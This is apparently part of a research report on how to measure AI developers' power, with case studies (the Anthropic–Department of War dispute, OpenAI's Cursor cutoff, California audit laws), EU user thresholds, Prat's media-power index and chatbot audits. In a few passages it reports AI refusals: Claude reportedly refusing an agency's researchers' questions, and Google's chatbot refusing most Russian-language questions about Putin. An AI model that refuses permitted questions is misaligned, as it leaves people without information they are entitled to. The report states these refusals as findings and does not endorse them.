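In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the corporation but can appoint and remove all its directors. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary for a coalition of campaign groups, Bracy (2026) explains that this control comes from a special class of share. The foundation could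 therefore sell its whole 26 per cent and still control the board.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, so on paper either Altman or the committee can stop a release.

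The 2023 board also had a clear legal right to fire Altman, but its decision lasted four days. The new rights are therefore weak evidence of control until somebody uses them against serious opposition. The most useful evidence would be a release that Altman wanted and the committee stopped. Outsiders might never hear of one, because companies don't have to publish much about how they are governed, as the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker. She also noted that many of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board, although the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

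Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. It is unclear from the prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

### The dispute over military uses of Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, began with a contract term. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited them from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for anything lawful. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that summarises a federal appeals court's opinion, gives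 these dates:

- **January 2026:** Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directs the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- **24 February:** Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demands that the company accept such a term by 27 February.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refuses.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally determines that Claude presents a significant supply chain risk.
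- **6 March:** The department's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

This dispute is unusually good evidence for a coding sheet because both sides' preferences were on record before the outcome, and the demand, refusal and penalty came in a clear order.

The courts then split over the penalty. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that her decision called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The department could still stop using Claude. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Lin blocked a wider campaign in which the government ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

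On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the Californian case concerns risk from an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The appeals court could therefore rule for the government without rejecting Lin's reasoning. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

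Each side could refuse the other's terms but could not impose its own, so a single entry for "who won" would leave out most of the outcome. The department did not get Anthropic to accept the new term, so Dahl's M, the change that one actor causes in the probability of another's response, was zero on that question. Anthropic did not get the department to keep using Claude under the company's restrictions. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department has now stopped using the company's products. Anthropic has prevailed so far on whether the government could also cut it off from other agencies and from contractors' unrelated work.

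How much each side lost by resisting is harder to code. Anthropic lost the department's business and some of its contractors', and the department had to replace Claude. The original 180 days would have ended on 2 September, but Mondaq gives a deadline of 30 September. The delay is poor evidence of how dependent the department was on Claude, because the litigation may have slowed the department down, or Claude may have been difficult to replace.

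Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot for how the risks of concentrated power will materialise, but it's debatable whose power should cause concern. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government's evidence included Anthropic's assertion that a potential military operation would violate Claude's terms of use. So a private company was claiming a say in how the armed forces could use its product. The government also submitted evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The court accepted that Claude's training could constrain the department even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery, so a developer may be able to block a use without taking any further action.

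The government excluded a supplier that had refused a contract term, and the appeals court allowed this without proof of hostile intent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that agencies could now use the same law against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with government aims. This case is better evidence of a limit on developers' power than of its growth.

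### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

A developer can also withdraw its model from a company that has built a product on it. Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, offered its users models from OpenAI and other developers. Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end the contract on 12 November and would not supply new models before then.

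OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated those terms. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership, which gave it a veto it would not have had if Cursor had stayed independent.

How much the threat could achieve depended on what Cursor would lose. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of its user traffic. A rough estimate of the revenue at risk is:

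Loss = R × s × d

R is the customer's annual revenue, s is the share of its business that relies on the developer's model, and d is the fraction of that business that would leave rather than switch models. AI Central's *Access Revoked* puts Cursor's annualised revenue at roughly $4 billion. If revenue is proportional to traffic and a fifth of the affected business left, Cursor would lose $4 billion × 0.05 × 0.2 = $40 million a year, or 1 per cent of its revenue. A similar company that relied on OpenAI for 60 per cent of its traffic and lost half of that business would lose 30 per cent of its revenue.

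Cursor's real loss could have been smaller, because its users could have connected the tool to OpenAI's models with access bought directly from OpenAI or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* adds that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. But the 5 per cent figure covers only models that Cursor already had. If OpenAI's next model, Astra, had been far better than its rivals, Cursor could have lost many more customers without it.

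OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended Cursor's access when the deadline arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The tool, now called Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gains Astra. OpenAI gets stronger protections over how others use its models and their outputs.

It isn't clear who prevailed. OpenAI may have used the threat to get protections it couldn't have obtained otherwise, or it may have backed down because it wanted the business. Neither side has disclosed the financial terms, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that almost nothing is known about the new safeguards. Clubic also relays guesses by the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centre space to OpenAI. A researcher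 who coded the case in September would have recorded a successful veto, but by December should have coded the winner as unknown.

Earlier cases suggest that developers mainly use this power when a customer is, or may soon belong to, a competitor. According to AI Central, Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access after discovering that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking.

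Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but researchers could record the same details about such cases every year. They could note how much notice the customer received (76 days for Cursor), how much of its business used the model, how many substitutes it had, and what it conceded to keep or regain access. Concessions would be better evidence of power than the number of cutoffs, because a developer whose customers always give in would never need to cut anyone off.

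### California's audit laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, allows only registered auditors to carry out audits needed to comply with state law. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the laws are meant to prevent AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology.

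Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its support for both bills in a blog post on the day of the signing. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had opposed them. The post is very weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the outcome, even though a simple tally of wins and losses would count it as a win for the company. The legislature's session had ended on 31 August, so the post appeared at least nine days after legislators had finished voting. Earlier or private support might have affected their votes, but a researcher would need separate evidence of it.

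A calculation shows how little support followed by passage can prove. The odds that a company has influence change according to this rule:

New odds = old odds × P(evidence if the company has influence) / P(evidence if it has none)

Suppose a governor signs 85 per cent of AI bills if a company has no influence over him, and 90 per cent of those the company supports if it does. If he signs a bill the company supported, the odds that it has influence are multiplied by 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. Someone who thought influence was 50 per cent likely should now think it is about 51 per cent likely.

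Drafting records could be much more informative. Suppose an influential company gets its requested wording into 30 per cent of bills, while similar wording appears in 5 per cent of bills without any request. Finding the company's wording in a final text would multiply the odds of influence by six, raising the probability from 50 to about 86 per cent. Researchers would compare each version of a bill with the letters and meeting notes that preceded it, then check whether anybody else had asked for the same change.

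Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that the Californian laws don't require developers to undergo an audit, and that under one of them an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm. Both features suit developers, so a researcher would want to know whether any earlier draft required audits, who asked for the liability provision, and when.

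OpenAI may therefore have given up little by offering its support, although other laws could make the audit rules more demanding. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes a law signed on 10 September that requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. It also reports that Newsom signed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. A labour federation had sponsored that bill, and the business group CalChamber had opposed it. A register of only the bills that AI companies backed would omit business defeats like this one.

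It would also miss proposals that never reached a vote. Nine days after signing the audit laws, Newsom issued an executive order raising the possibility of stationing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies and advancing a government-verified "kill switch". The two audit laws required neither. Legislators may have thought these ideas impractical or never considered them, so their absence from the bills would be a case of agenda control only if evidence connected it to an AI company.

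### What lobbying and campaign spending can add

Spending records can help identify what a company wanted before the outcome was known. If a company reports lobbying on a bill in March, it was interested in that bill before it made a statement in September. The records are more useful when they name the bill, the official and the position taken, because a yearly total could cover tax, data centres and copyright as well as AI safety.

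Spending is also part of the cost of using power, which Harsanyi wanted any measure to include. An index that simply awarded points for spending would therefore wrongly rank a company that spent $5 million on an amendment above one that could get the same amendment with a phone call.

Comparing spending with success doesn't settle the question either, because companies spend most where they expect trouble. Suppose a developer spends $2 million on each of five bills it expects to lose and wins one, then spends almost nothing on five popular bills and wins them all. Its success rate is 20 per cent with heavy spending and 100 per cent without, but it might have lost all five difficult bills without the spending. Researchers need to compare bills that had similar prospects beforehand, and to include spending by the company's opponents.

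Campaign spending raises another problem because its effects can outlast the election. If an AI company helps defeat a legislator who proposed strict rules, other legislators may avoid the subject for years, even if the company spends nothing more. A researcher who sees one large payment and no later ones might wrongly conclude that the company has lost interest in politics.

Meetings are even weaker evidence. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* reports that Altman held bilateral meetings with G7 leaders in June 2026, under a protocol normally associated with states. These meetings show that governments think he matters. A meeting would count as evidence of power over a decision only if it came before a change he had asked for.

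### The four cases compared

| | OpenAI's chief executive | Military uses of Claude | Cursor's access | California's audit laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Issue** | Should Altman stay? | May the department put Claude to any lawful use? | Will OpenAI go on supplying Cursor? | Should the state set rules for AI auditors? |
| **Actors** | Board, Altman, employees, investors | Anthropic, Department of War, courts | OpenAI, SpaceX, Cursor, rival developers | Legislators, governor, OpenAI, trade association |
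| **Preferences** | Board wanted him out; employees and investors wanted him back | Department wanted no extra limits; Anthropic wanted two | OpenAI wanted to end the contract; Cursor wanted to resolve the dispute | Bills' authors wanted outside checks; OpenAI declared support on signing day; trade association opposed |
| **Vetoes** | Board by right; employees and investors in practice | Either side could refuse the contract; courts could block the penalty | OpenAI, for a limited time after the takeover | Legislature and governor |
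| **Outcome** | Altman back after four days; most of the directors who removed him left | No agreement; department stopped using Claude; court blocked the wider ban | New agreement in December 2026 | Both bills became law |
| **Cost of resisting** | High for the board | Lost business for Anthropic; replacing Claude for the department | Probably low for Cursor, less certain without Astra | Unknown |
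| **Who prevailed** | Altman and his supporters | Depends on the question | Unknown | Bills' authors; OpenAI's influence not shown |

None of the four is a clear case of an AI developer overruling an outsider. The easiest victories seldom become public disputes, so this isn't evidence that developers rarely overrule outsiders. A developer might have 100 disagreements with customers in a year. If 90 customers give in quietly and ten resist in public, five of them successfully, the developer has prevailed in 95 disagreements, but its public record is five wins and five losses. If customers are more afraid of it the next year, 98 might give in quietly and one of the other two might win. The developer's real success rate would then rise to 99 per cent, while its public success rate would stay at 50 per cent and the number of public disputes would fall from ten to two.

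Fear could produce this pattern in government contracting too. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. A fall in the number of disputes after 2026 might therefore mean that the government had become more powerful, not that it and its suppliers agreed more often. Similarly, a start-up that had watched the Windsurf and Cursor cases might turn down an offer from its model supplier's rival for fear of losing access to the supplier's models, and no dispute would appear in the register.

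The preferences in the register may also be unreliable, because people in a dispute often speak for effect. Musk said he "couldn't care less" about the Cursor cutoff, but just over three months later his company signed a deal to prevent it. Truell had a reason to emphasise the 5 per cent figure, since a company that appears not to need a supplier can bargain harder. When OpenAI supported the Californian bills, it also called for mandatory national safety requirements, which would be a low-risk position for any company that didn't expect Congress to act. A statement is better evidence when the speaker could lose something by making it. Anthropic's refusal in February is a good example, because it came when the company was at risk of losing a large customer.

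### What a register of disputes would need

A register could show a trend only if researchers decided in advance which events belonged in it. If they chose cases from the news, the register would reflect journalists' interest as well as developers' power. They could instead include every takeover of a company that builds on another developer's model, every AI bill introduced in the same ten legislatures, and every large government AI contract due for renewal. Many of these events would involve no visible conflict, so researchers could also interview a sample of customers in confidence to learn who had accepted terms they would have preferred to refuse, and why.

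The register would also need fixed times for checking outcomes, perhaps three months and a year after each dispute began. Otherwise, researchers might record old cases after they were settled and recent ones before. The register should keep different kinds of decision separate, because a rise in contract disputes could offset a fall in legislative ones and leave the average unchanged.

Two people should code each case without seeing each other's answers. Their raw rate of agreement can be misleading, since they would sometimes agree by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

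κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent and chance would produce 50 per cent, κ is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. Cases such as the Claude dispute would lower the figure unless the coders split them into narrower questions first.

Finally, the register would need far more than four cases. If developers' success rate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, researchers would need about 93 independent disputes in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the 5 per cent significance level. With 20 disputes in each period, the margin of error on the difference would be about 30 percentage points, larger than the rise. Famous confrontations are too rare to supply that many cases, so most entries would have to be ordinary contract renewals and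 little-known bills.

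## User numbers, surveys and legal thresholds

Most people who use a chatbot never negotiate with its developer, so they would not appear in a register of disputes, but researchers can still count them. A source's reach, the share of a population that uses it at all in a given period, limits how many people its owner can influence directly. Some laws also use reach to decide which companies need closer supervision.

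### What OpenAI reports to the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires search engines to publish their average number of monthly active users in the EU at least once every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of 185.6 million monthly active users for ChatGPT search in the six months to 30 September 2026. If nobody is counted twice, that is about 41 per cent of the EU's roughly 450 million people.

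The earlier figures in the table come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, Williams and Meijer's *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI is the original source of all these figures.

| Period ending | Average monthly users in the EU | Increase |
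|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 30.1 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 79.1 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 38.7 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 26.5 million |

The count more than quadrupled in the last 18 months of the series, but some of that growth may not have come from new users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that OpenAI has fully integrated search into ChatGPT since 2023. Someone who had used ChatGPT for years would have entered the count when the chatbot first searched the web for them.

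Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the count also leaves out people who use ChatGPT without search, since the chatbot can answer without searching. OpenAI warns against using the figure for anything except compliance with the DSA. It is still the best available series for one company in one region, as long as readers don't take it for a count of all ChatGPT users.

Sensor Tower's independent estimate of over 1.1 billion monthly users covers the whole world and all uses of ChatGPT, so it can't be used to check OpenAI's European figure. An outside check would be valuable because a company may prefer to give investors a high number and regulators a low one.

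### Who gets news from chatbots

Neither count shows what people use the chatbot for. The best international evidence on chatbot use for news is the Digital News Report, which draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, commissioned by the Reuters Institute (2026) at the University of Oxford. The report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 per cent of respondents used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent in 2025, but only 1 per cent called AI their main source of news.

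Older ways of getting news still reach far more people. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) gives the report's figures as 54 per cent for social media and video networks, 52 per cent for television and 51 per cent for news organisations' websites and apps.

Growth in the use of chatbots for news came mainly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports no rise in the UK or the US. Each market has about 2,000 respondents on average, so a national figure of 10 per cent has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, even if the sample is otherwise perfect. A one-point change in a single country could easily be chance, but the three-point worldwide rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

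The survey took place online, which probably inflates the figures. People without internet access can't use a chatbot or answer the survey, so 10 per cent of respondents is likely to be less than 10 per cent of the population, especially in poorer countries.

The word "news" may instead lead a survey to undercount people who get political information from chatbots. A voter who asks a chatbot which party would lower her rent may not think of the reply as news, and may answer no. A survey about power over voters would need to ask separately about candidates, policies and how to vote.

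The Reuters Institute found that 18 per cent of the most intensive news consumers used chatbots weekly, compared with 7 per cent of people who get news once a day. Weekly use was 17 per cent in the youngest age group and 5 per cent in the oldest. It was also above average at both political extremes, at 16 per cent on the far left and 15 per cent on the far right. The institute attributes this partly to these groups' greater interest in news.

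In the 45 markets where the institute asked, 42 per cent of those who used chatbots for news had asked follow-up questions, and 33 per cent had asked a chatbot to judge whether a source was reliable. Judging sources gives a developer a kind of influence that a newspaper rarely has, because a user who is told that a newspaper is unreliable may stop reading it altogether, not just doubt one article.

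Among chatbot users, 44 per cent trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent among non-users. People may start using chatbots because they trust them, or come to trust them through use, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

A user who opens the original article can check the chatbot's version. Across 27 markets, 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to a news source, compared with 19 per cent from search engines. Only 9 per cent of respondents in those markets used chatbots for news, so about 44 per cent of those users (4/9) regularly clicked through. Because the published figures are rounded, this share could be anywhere from 37 to 53 per cent, and respondents may exaggerate how often they click through.

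### From reach to attention

Reach treats a person who gets all her news from a chatbot the same as a person who consults it alongside nine newspapers. Attention share corrects this. It is a source's share of each person's information intake, averaged over the population. The economist Andrea Prat (2015), in *Media Power*, calculates it by dividing each person's attention equally among the sources they follow:

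a = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here n is the number of people. For each person, g is 1 divided by the number of sources they follow, or 0 if they don't follow the source in question.

Suppose Maria uses only a chatbot, Tom uses the chatbot and a newspaper, and Priya uses the chatbot and three other sources.

| Person | Sources followed | Chatbot's share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1 | 1 |
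| Tom | 2 | 1/2 |
| Priya | 4 | 1/4 |
| Average | | 7/12, or 58% |

The chatbot's reach is 100 per cent and its attention share is 58 per cent. If Maria starts reading two newspapers, the chatbot's share of her attention falls to 1/3 and its overall attention share falls to 36 per cent. Its reach stays at 100 per cent, so a count of users would not show the change.

Prat developed the measure because market data can make news look more competitive than it is. He cites Herfindahl-Hirschman indices of 545 for US radio, 253 for television and 191 for daily newspapers, all very low. But many Americans followed only a few sources, often television networks, so a handful of owners still had large attention shares.

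### Prat's worst-case index

Prat defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters choose a candidate they would reject if reporting were unbiased. Nobody knows in advance how voters would react to a determined attempt at manipulation, so he calculates the most power an organisation could have under assumptions that favour the manipulator:

- The owner cares only about getting candidate A elected, and not about profit or reputation.
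- The owner's outlets publish only news that favours A, while all other outlets report honestly.
- Voters don't suspect the bias and don't switch to other sources.
- Voters may remember only a few of the news items they see.

Let σ be the fraction of honest news items that favour the other candidate, B. When σ is above 1/2, B is the better candidate. If each voter remembers one item, the chance that it is an honest item favouring B is (1 − a)σ. A's share of the vote is therefore:

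A's vote = 1 − (1 − a)σ

A can still get half the vote when σ is as high as 1 / (2(1 − a)). Prat's index, Π, is the gap in quality between the candidates at that point, 2σ − 1, which simplifies to:

Π = a / (1 − a), up to a maximum of 1

An index of 0 means the organisation can't change the result, and 1 means it can elect anyone. With an attention share of 7/12, the formula gives 7/5, which is above the maximum, so the chatbot in the example scores 1. In an electorate made up equally of people like Maria, Tom and Priya, A would win 58 per cent of the vote even if every honest news item favoured B. After Maria starts reading her two newspapers, the index falls to 0.57.

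That figure still assumes that everyone remembers just one item. The full worst-case index lets memory vary between groups of voters and uses whichever combination helps the owner most. Half of what Tom sees comes from the chatbot and favours A. Unless B is perfect, some of his newspaper's items favour A too, so a Tom who remembered everything would see a majority for A. If Maria and Priya each remembered a single item, at least a third of people like Maria and a quarter of people like Priya would also vote for A. This adds up to at least 53 per cent, so the worst-case index is 1 again, even with Maria's newspapers. (Prat's 2015 draft prints the worst-case formula as 1 − σ, but its worked example uses 2σ − 1.)

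The index falls dramatically if most voters resist manipulation. Prat also calculated a version based on studies of real elections. For television, he used an estimate of how Fox News affected voting, which implied that 91 per cent of voters were immune. For newspapers, he used studies that had found no effect. The formula becomes:

Π = ma / (1 − ma)

where m is the share of voters who can be manipulated. With m at 0.09 and the original attention share of 7/12, the chatbot's index drops from 1 to about 0.055. If chatbots affect voters the way newspapers did in those studies, it drops to zero. Attention data alone can't narrow this range, which is why experiments on persuasion matter.

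Prat estimated that News Corp, the owner of Fox News and the Wall Street Journal, could in principle have overturned a 22-percentage-point lead in the United States in 2012 if each voter remembered one news item. The version based on real elections gave the company a 9 per cent chance of swinging a presidential election. The companies' ranking was much more stable than their scores, so the index is better for comparing organisations than for predicting how many votes one could move.

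### How much attention chatbots could have

Prat's calculations for the United States use data up to 2012. Kennedy and Prat (2019) extended the work to 36 countries with a Reuters Institute survey from early 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT's release. Neither set of results includes an AI chatbot. An up-to-date calculation would need data on which combination of sources each respondent used, because national totals don't show who relies on a chatbot alone.

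The 2026 totals do allow a rough upper limit. The Online Citizen reports that adding chatbots to social media and video networks raises their combined reach from 54 to 56 per cent. So only about 2 per cent of respondents used a chatbot for news without also using social media or video. The other 8 per cent who used chatbots had at least one other source, which means that no single chatbot could have more than half of their attention. Even if all of these people used the same chatbot, its attention share could not be much above:

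0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 1/2 = 0.06, or 6 per cent

The true figure for any one chatbot is probably well below this, because people use different chatbots and those who follow the news closely tend to have many sources. If 9 per cent of voters could be manipulated, as in Prat's estimate for television, a chatbot with a 6 per cent attention share would control about 0.5 per cent of the vote, enough to decide a very close election but few others. The limit is an average across 48 markets and is based on rounded figures, so it could be too low for some countries.

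A British regulator has acted on attention shares of about this size. *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat's 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the proposed takeover of the broadcaster Sky by Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox in 2017. Sky had about 6 per cent of the UK's attention to news, and Murdoch's News Corp had about 3 per cent. The European Commission cleared the deal on competition grounds, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that it could be against the public interest because it would put about 10 per cent of attention under one owner. The CMA recommended selling the whole of Sky News. The companies never completed the merger.

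The CMA's data came from face-to-face interviews with 2,894 people, who said which news sources they used "nowadays". Reuters Institute respondents in 2017 ticked the sources they had used in the last week. Someone who reads a newspaper once a month might mention it in the first survey but not the second, and mentioning it would lower the attention share of their other sources. A regulator that compared attention shares over time would have to keep the wording of the survey questions the same.

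Chatbots also make it harder to decide what counts as a source. When a chatbot summarises a newspaper article, the newspaper did the reporting but the chatbot chose the article and the wording. Prat treated news aggregators such as Google News as separate sources, and noted that an aggregator free to alter its algorithm could bias the news as much as any publisher. Treating chatbots the same way seems right when the question is who could distort the news. But the 2020 essay urges extreme caution in interpreting attention shares for platforms whose selection of stories is opaque.

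### How the law uses these numbers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places additional legal duties on search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot on the list. The other two designated search engines are Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* (2026).

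From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to elections, public security, fundamental rights and users' health. Search Engine Journal lists further duties, including a yearly outside audit and data access for approved researchers, and reports a maximum fine of 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. If ChatGPT search stayed below 45 million users for a whole year, the Commission could withdraw the designation.

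Designation was slow compared with ChatGPT's growth. OpenAI's user count first exceeded the threshold in the six months to September 2025. The Commission designated the service 11 months after that period ended, and OpenAI then had four months to comply with the extra duties.

The threshold also applies only to certain types of service. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and relied on its web search feature when classifying it, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. A chatbot with 100 million European users but no web search might fall outside the category. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ChatGPT's ordinary chat function could still come under the risk assessment as a "related system", but this is unsettled.

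The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses must go through to reach their customers. Under the Act as adopted in 2022, a company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds for both size and users. It must have either annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, and it must offer the same service in at least three member states. That service must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

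The DMA does not list generative AI as a covered service, but it does list online search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore think gatekeeper status for OpenAI "no longer looks far-fetched". The three-year test would delay it. ChatGPT search was far below 45 million users in 2024, so if the DMA count resembled the DSA one, the earliest qualifying years would be 2025, 2026 and 2027. The Commission can also, after a market investigation, designate a company that misses the numerical tests.

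The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, even if nobody outside the company has used it. The Commission can designate other models on grounds that include their capabilities and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high market impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

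The UK's "strategic market status" depends more on judgement. Under a 2024 law, a company must have worldwide turnover above £25 billion or UK turnover above £1 billion, but it must also have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a particular digital activity. One ground for strategic significance is the ability to determine or substantially influence how other companies behave, which is close to the definition of power over others. In October 2025, the CMA gave Google this status in general search. The decision covered AI Overviews and AI Mode in Google Search but not the Gemini assistant.

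| Law | Main numerical test | AI services covered |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | ChatGPT, designated in August 2026 |
| Digital Markets Act | Turnover or market value, plus 45 million end users and 10,000 business users for three years | No separate category for generative AI |
| AI Act | Over 10²⁵ calculations in training | Any general-purpose model above the line, unless its developer rebuts the presumption |
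| UK strategic market status | Turnover over £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK | AI features in Google Search, designated in October 2025 |

### Size compared with dependence

A service can have many users who don't depend on it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* proposes a test with no size threshold. Under this test, the risk to human rights is greatest when four conditions are all met: the service is important for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and people can't get them effectively reviewed. The paper doesn't attach numbers to these conditions, but each could have an indicator.

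| Condition | Possible indicator | Closest legal test |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Share of users who would lose work, income or a public service without it | Strategic significance in the UK |
| Difficulty of replacement | Time and cost of moving to another provider | Entrenched position under the DMA and UK law |
| Opacity | Share of decisions for which the person affected can get the real reasons | None, though the DSA imposes audits after designation |
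| Lack of review | Share of complaints that reach someone able to change the decision | None |

The two approaches can give opposite results. Roblox, a gaming platform, has about 46.6 million monthly users in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal. It therefore qualifies for the strictest tier of the DSA, although most players could find another game. The designation is reasonable because the DSA also aims to protect children, but it is weak evidence that Roblox has power over anyone's livelihood.

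At the other extreme, suppose a welfare agency uses a specialised model to assess 300,000 claimants a year. The claimants need the money and can't choose another agency. If the agency doesn't explain its decisions and rejects appeals automatically, all four conditions hold, but the model's user count is less than 1 per cent of the DSA threshold.

ChatGPT is somewhere in between. A very large number of people use it, but few people call AI their main source of news, and ChatGPT's falling market share suggests that many users can switch. The second condition applies only weakly to those users. It may apply much more strongly to a company that has built its product around OpenAI's models, so a single score for ChatGPT would combine users in very different positions.

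With a numerical threshold, a company can tell in advance whether it is likely to qualify, and a regulator can demand information without first proving dependence. Judging the four conditions would take longer and cause more disputes. A regulator could use size to decide which companies must provide data, then use the four conditions to decide which services need stronger remedies. It could assess small systems that make important decisions through a separate process.

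The four conditions can also show improvements that a user count would not. If the welfare agency gave every claimant a prompt appeal to an official who could overturn the model's decision, the number of people assessed would still be 300,000 a year, but the fourth condition would no longer hold.

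## Audits of what AI systems say and cite

Attention shares measure how much of people's information comes from a chatbot, but not what the chatbot's answers contain. Researchers can study the answers with an audit, in which they ask several AI systems a fixed set of questions, repeat the questions in different languages and on different dates, and code every answer by the same rules.

### How an audit works

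Suppose researchers ask five chatbots whether a city should ban cars from its centre. For each answer, they could record:

- the sources, meaning which outlets the answer cites and who owns them
- the slant, on a scale from firmly against the ban to firmly in favour
- omissions, meaning which facts from a checklist are missing
- refusals, where the chatbot declines to answer or to take a side.

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers need to ask it repeatedly. With 50 repetitions, a refusal rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a rise to 58 per cent a month later could easily be chance.

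An audit's results can depend as much on the questions as on the chatbot. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues in which 25 of 26 models scored as left-libertarian on a well-known political questionnaire. Barmettler found that most models leaned left on questionnaires, but their votes on 48 real Swiss referendums resembled those of moderates. The language of the questions also matters. Urman and Makhortykh found that Google's chatbot refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 per cent in English.

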